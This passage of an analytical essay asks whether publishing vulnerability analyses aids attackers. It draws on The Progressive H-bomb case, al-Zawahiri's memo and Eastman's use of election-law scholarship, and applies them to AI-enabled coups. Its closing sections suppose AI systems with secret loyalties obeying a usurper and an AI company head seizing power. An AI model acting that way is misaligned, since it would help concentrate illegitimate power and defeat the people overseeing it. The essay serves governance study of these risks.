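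### A bomb article and a memo

In 1979, the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced the article together from public sources and interviews because he thought secrecy kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned its publication because he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, though he did not regard it as a do-it-yourself guide. Six months later, a newspaper printed a letter by a computer programmer that contained similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article.

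No country is known to have used the article. A country would have needed an ordinary nuclear weapon before it could do so, and scientists who had built one could presumably work out what a journalist had. The programmer's letter is direct evidence of what would have happened without the article, since it suggests that suppressing one article would have gained little time. The lawsuit also gave the article more publicity than a small magazine could ever have paid for. But it is hard to find out what scientists in a secret weapons programme have read, so decades without known misuse are only weak reassurance, as they are for the H5N1 papers. For defenders, the article revealed no obvious weakness that governments could fix.

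There is better evidence that publicity can give an adversary an idea. In April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to al-Qaeda's military chief about biological weapons. He said al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by constantly worrying in public about how easily people could make them. The two men started a small programme the following month. The message was found on a computer in Kabul in 2001.

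Al-Zawahiri's message is the closest thing to conclusive evidence available. He was writing privately to a colleague at the time, with no obvious wish to flatter his enemies. The case also fits Bostrom's definition of an attention hazard, because the warnings drew attention to information that was already in print. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a Western book on the subject, which he called useful.

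But he was also arguing for a new programme, and the enemy's fear of biological weapons would have helped his case even if the idea had come from elsewhere. Bin Laden had already spoken of acquiring weapons of mass destruction as a religious duty, so al-Qaeda might have turned to biological weapons without the warnings, perhaps later. The programme is not known to have produced a usable weapon, so the warnings seem to have raised the chance of an attempt more than the chance of success. They also helped persuade the US government to spend more on defences. The memo is therefore evidence that the warnings did harm, but their net effect is unclear.

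### What the record leaves out

The evidence in all these cases is available because something went wrong for the person who left it. Al-Qaeda fled Kabul, Oufkir died after his plot failed, and congressional investigators obtained Eastman's emails. A plotter who succeeds controls the archives and has a strong incentive to credit popular support rather than a handbook.

The resulting bias can be large. Suppose that 100 plotters use a text and 60 of them succeed, where only 50 would have succeeded without it. Suppose also that evidence of the text's use comes to light for 40 per cent of the failures and 5 per cent of the successes. Historians would then know of 16 failures and three successes among the text's users, a success rate of 16 per cent. They might conclude that the text is useless, although it raised the true rate from 50 per cent to 60.

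The defenders' successes are at least as hard to see. An officer who gives up a plot because of a new safeguard may never tell anyone, and the officials who introduced it may not remember which report first suggested it. Evidence is missing on both sides, and nobody knows which side has more of it missing, so we cannot assume the gaps cancel out.

The people who do talk about influence often gain from it. Luttwak and his publisher sell more copies of his handbook if real plotters are known to have used it. Eastman was accused of inventing a theory, so he had an incentive to say that respected scholars had led him to it. Tribe had an obvious interest in denying that his work supported the plan. None of them is necessarily lying, but evidence that wasn't produced for an audience deserves more weight. That is the main reason to trust Eastman's passing remark about Foley's article, made while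 arranging a phone call, more than the list he gave at his trial.

The choice of cases can also determine the conclusion. Someone who wants to restrict publication can cite the al-Qaeda memo, and someone who wants to protect it can cite *The Progressive*. The cases in this section aren't a fair sample either, because people remember them for their dramatic events. A better study would choose its sample before looking for evidence of use. For example, researchers could list every law review article from 2000 to 2020 that identified a serious weakness in American election law, including forgotten ones, and then search court records, published emails and committee reports for signs that anyone used them.

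Such a search would produce a rate instead of an anecdote, but the rate would be imprecise. If researchers traced 30 articles and found that none had helped an attacker, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the share that do at about 10 per cent. That limit assumes the researchers would have found evidence of help if it existed. Researchers who read only the memos would have missed Eastman's reading of Foley.

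### How far the likeness goes

The Electoral Count Act is the closest of these cases to a governance analysis of AI-enabled coups. Kesavan and Foley wrote about weak points in institutions, wanted them fixed, and disclosed nothing secret. Their work reached the people around a president through lawyers and an enthusiastic amateur. A survey that asked only heads of state whether they had read Forethought's report would miss that route, so researchers should also ask advisers.

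Defenders may also be slow to respond to AI-enabled power grabs. Congress repaired the Act after its own members had witnessed a failed attempt to exploit it. If the first serious AI-enabled coup succeeds, there may be no free legislature left to learn from it. But some of the safeguards that Forethought recommends don't need legislation. A developer's managers can decide to start auditing its models for secret loyalties, whereas amending the Act required majorities in both houses and the president's signature.

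Oufkir's case is a poor guide to an AI-enabled coup, because he needed soldiers to cooperate and the leader of such a coup might not. Eastman's use of Kesavan's article might matter less for the same reason. A respectable citation can help a usurper persuade people such as a vice president's lawyer, but there are fewer people to persuade if AI systems obey him. As long as AI can replace only some of the people involved, however, the rest will still want to hear that what they are doing is lawful.

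Just as few countries could build a hydrogen bomb, few people are in a position to control the most capable AI. Those people can hire experts or ask the AI itself, so they may learn little from a published analysis. But physicists could check the hydrogen bomb article that Judge Warren was assessing, while an essay about institutions can't be checked in the same way.

The al-Qaeda memo is a better analogue for readers who had not considered AI-enabled power grabs. By al-Zawahiri's account, his enemies gave him an idea he had not thought of. The founders of leading AI companies had already thought about power grabs. In 2017, OpenAI's founders discussed the danger of an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can) in emails that came out years later through a lawsuit. That was eight years before Forethought's report, so the report's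 basic idea can have added little to what these readers knew. A general or president in a country with little AI may never have considered such a power grab.

AI could also improve the evidence. Oufkir's notes, if they existed, were in the margins of one book, whereas someone who plans with an AI system may leave a dated record of every question they asked and every document the system consulted. Investigators could then see whether a report came up before or after the plan changed, which is uncertain in Eastman's case. But they would need access to the logs, which the AI company keeps, and Forethought worries that the head of such a company could be the one trying to seize power.
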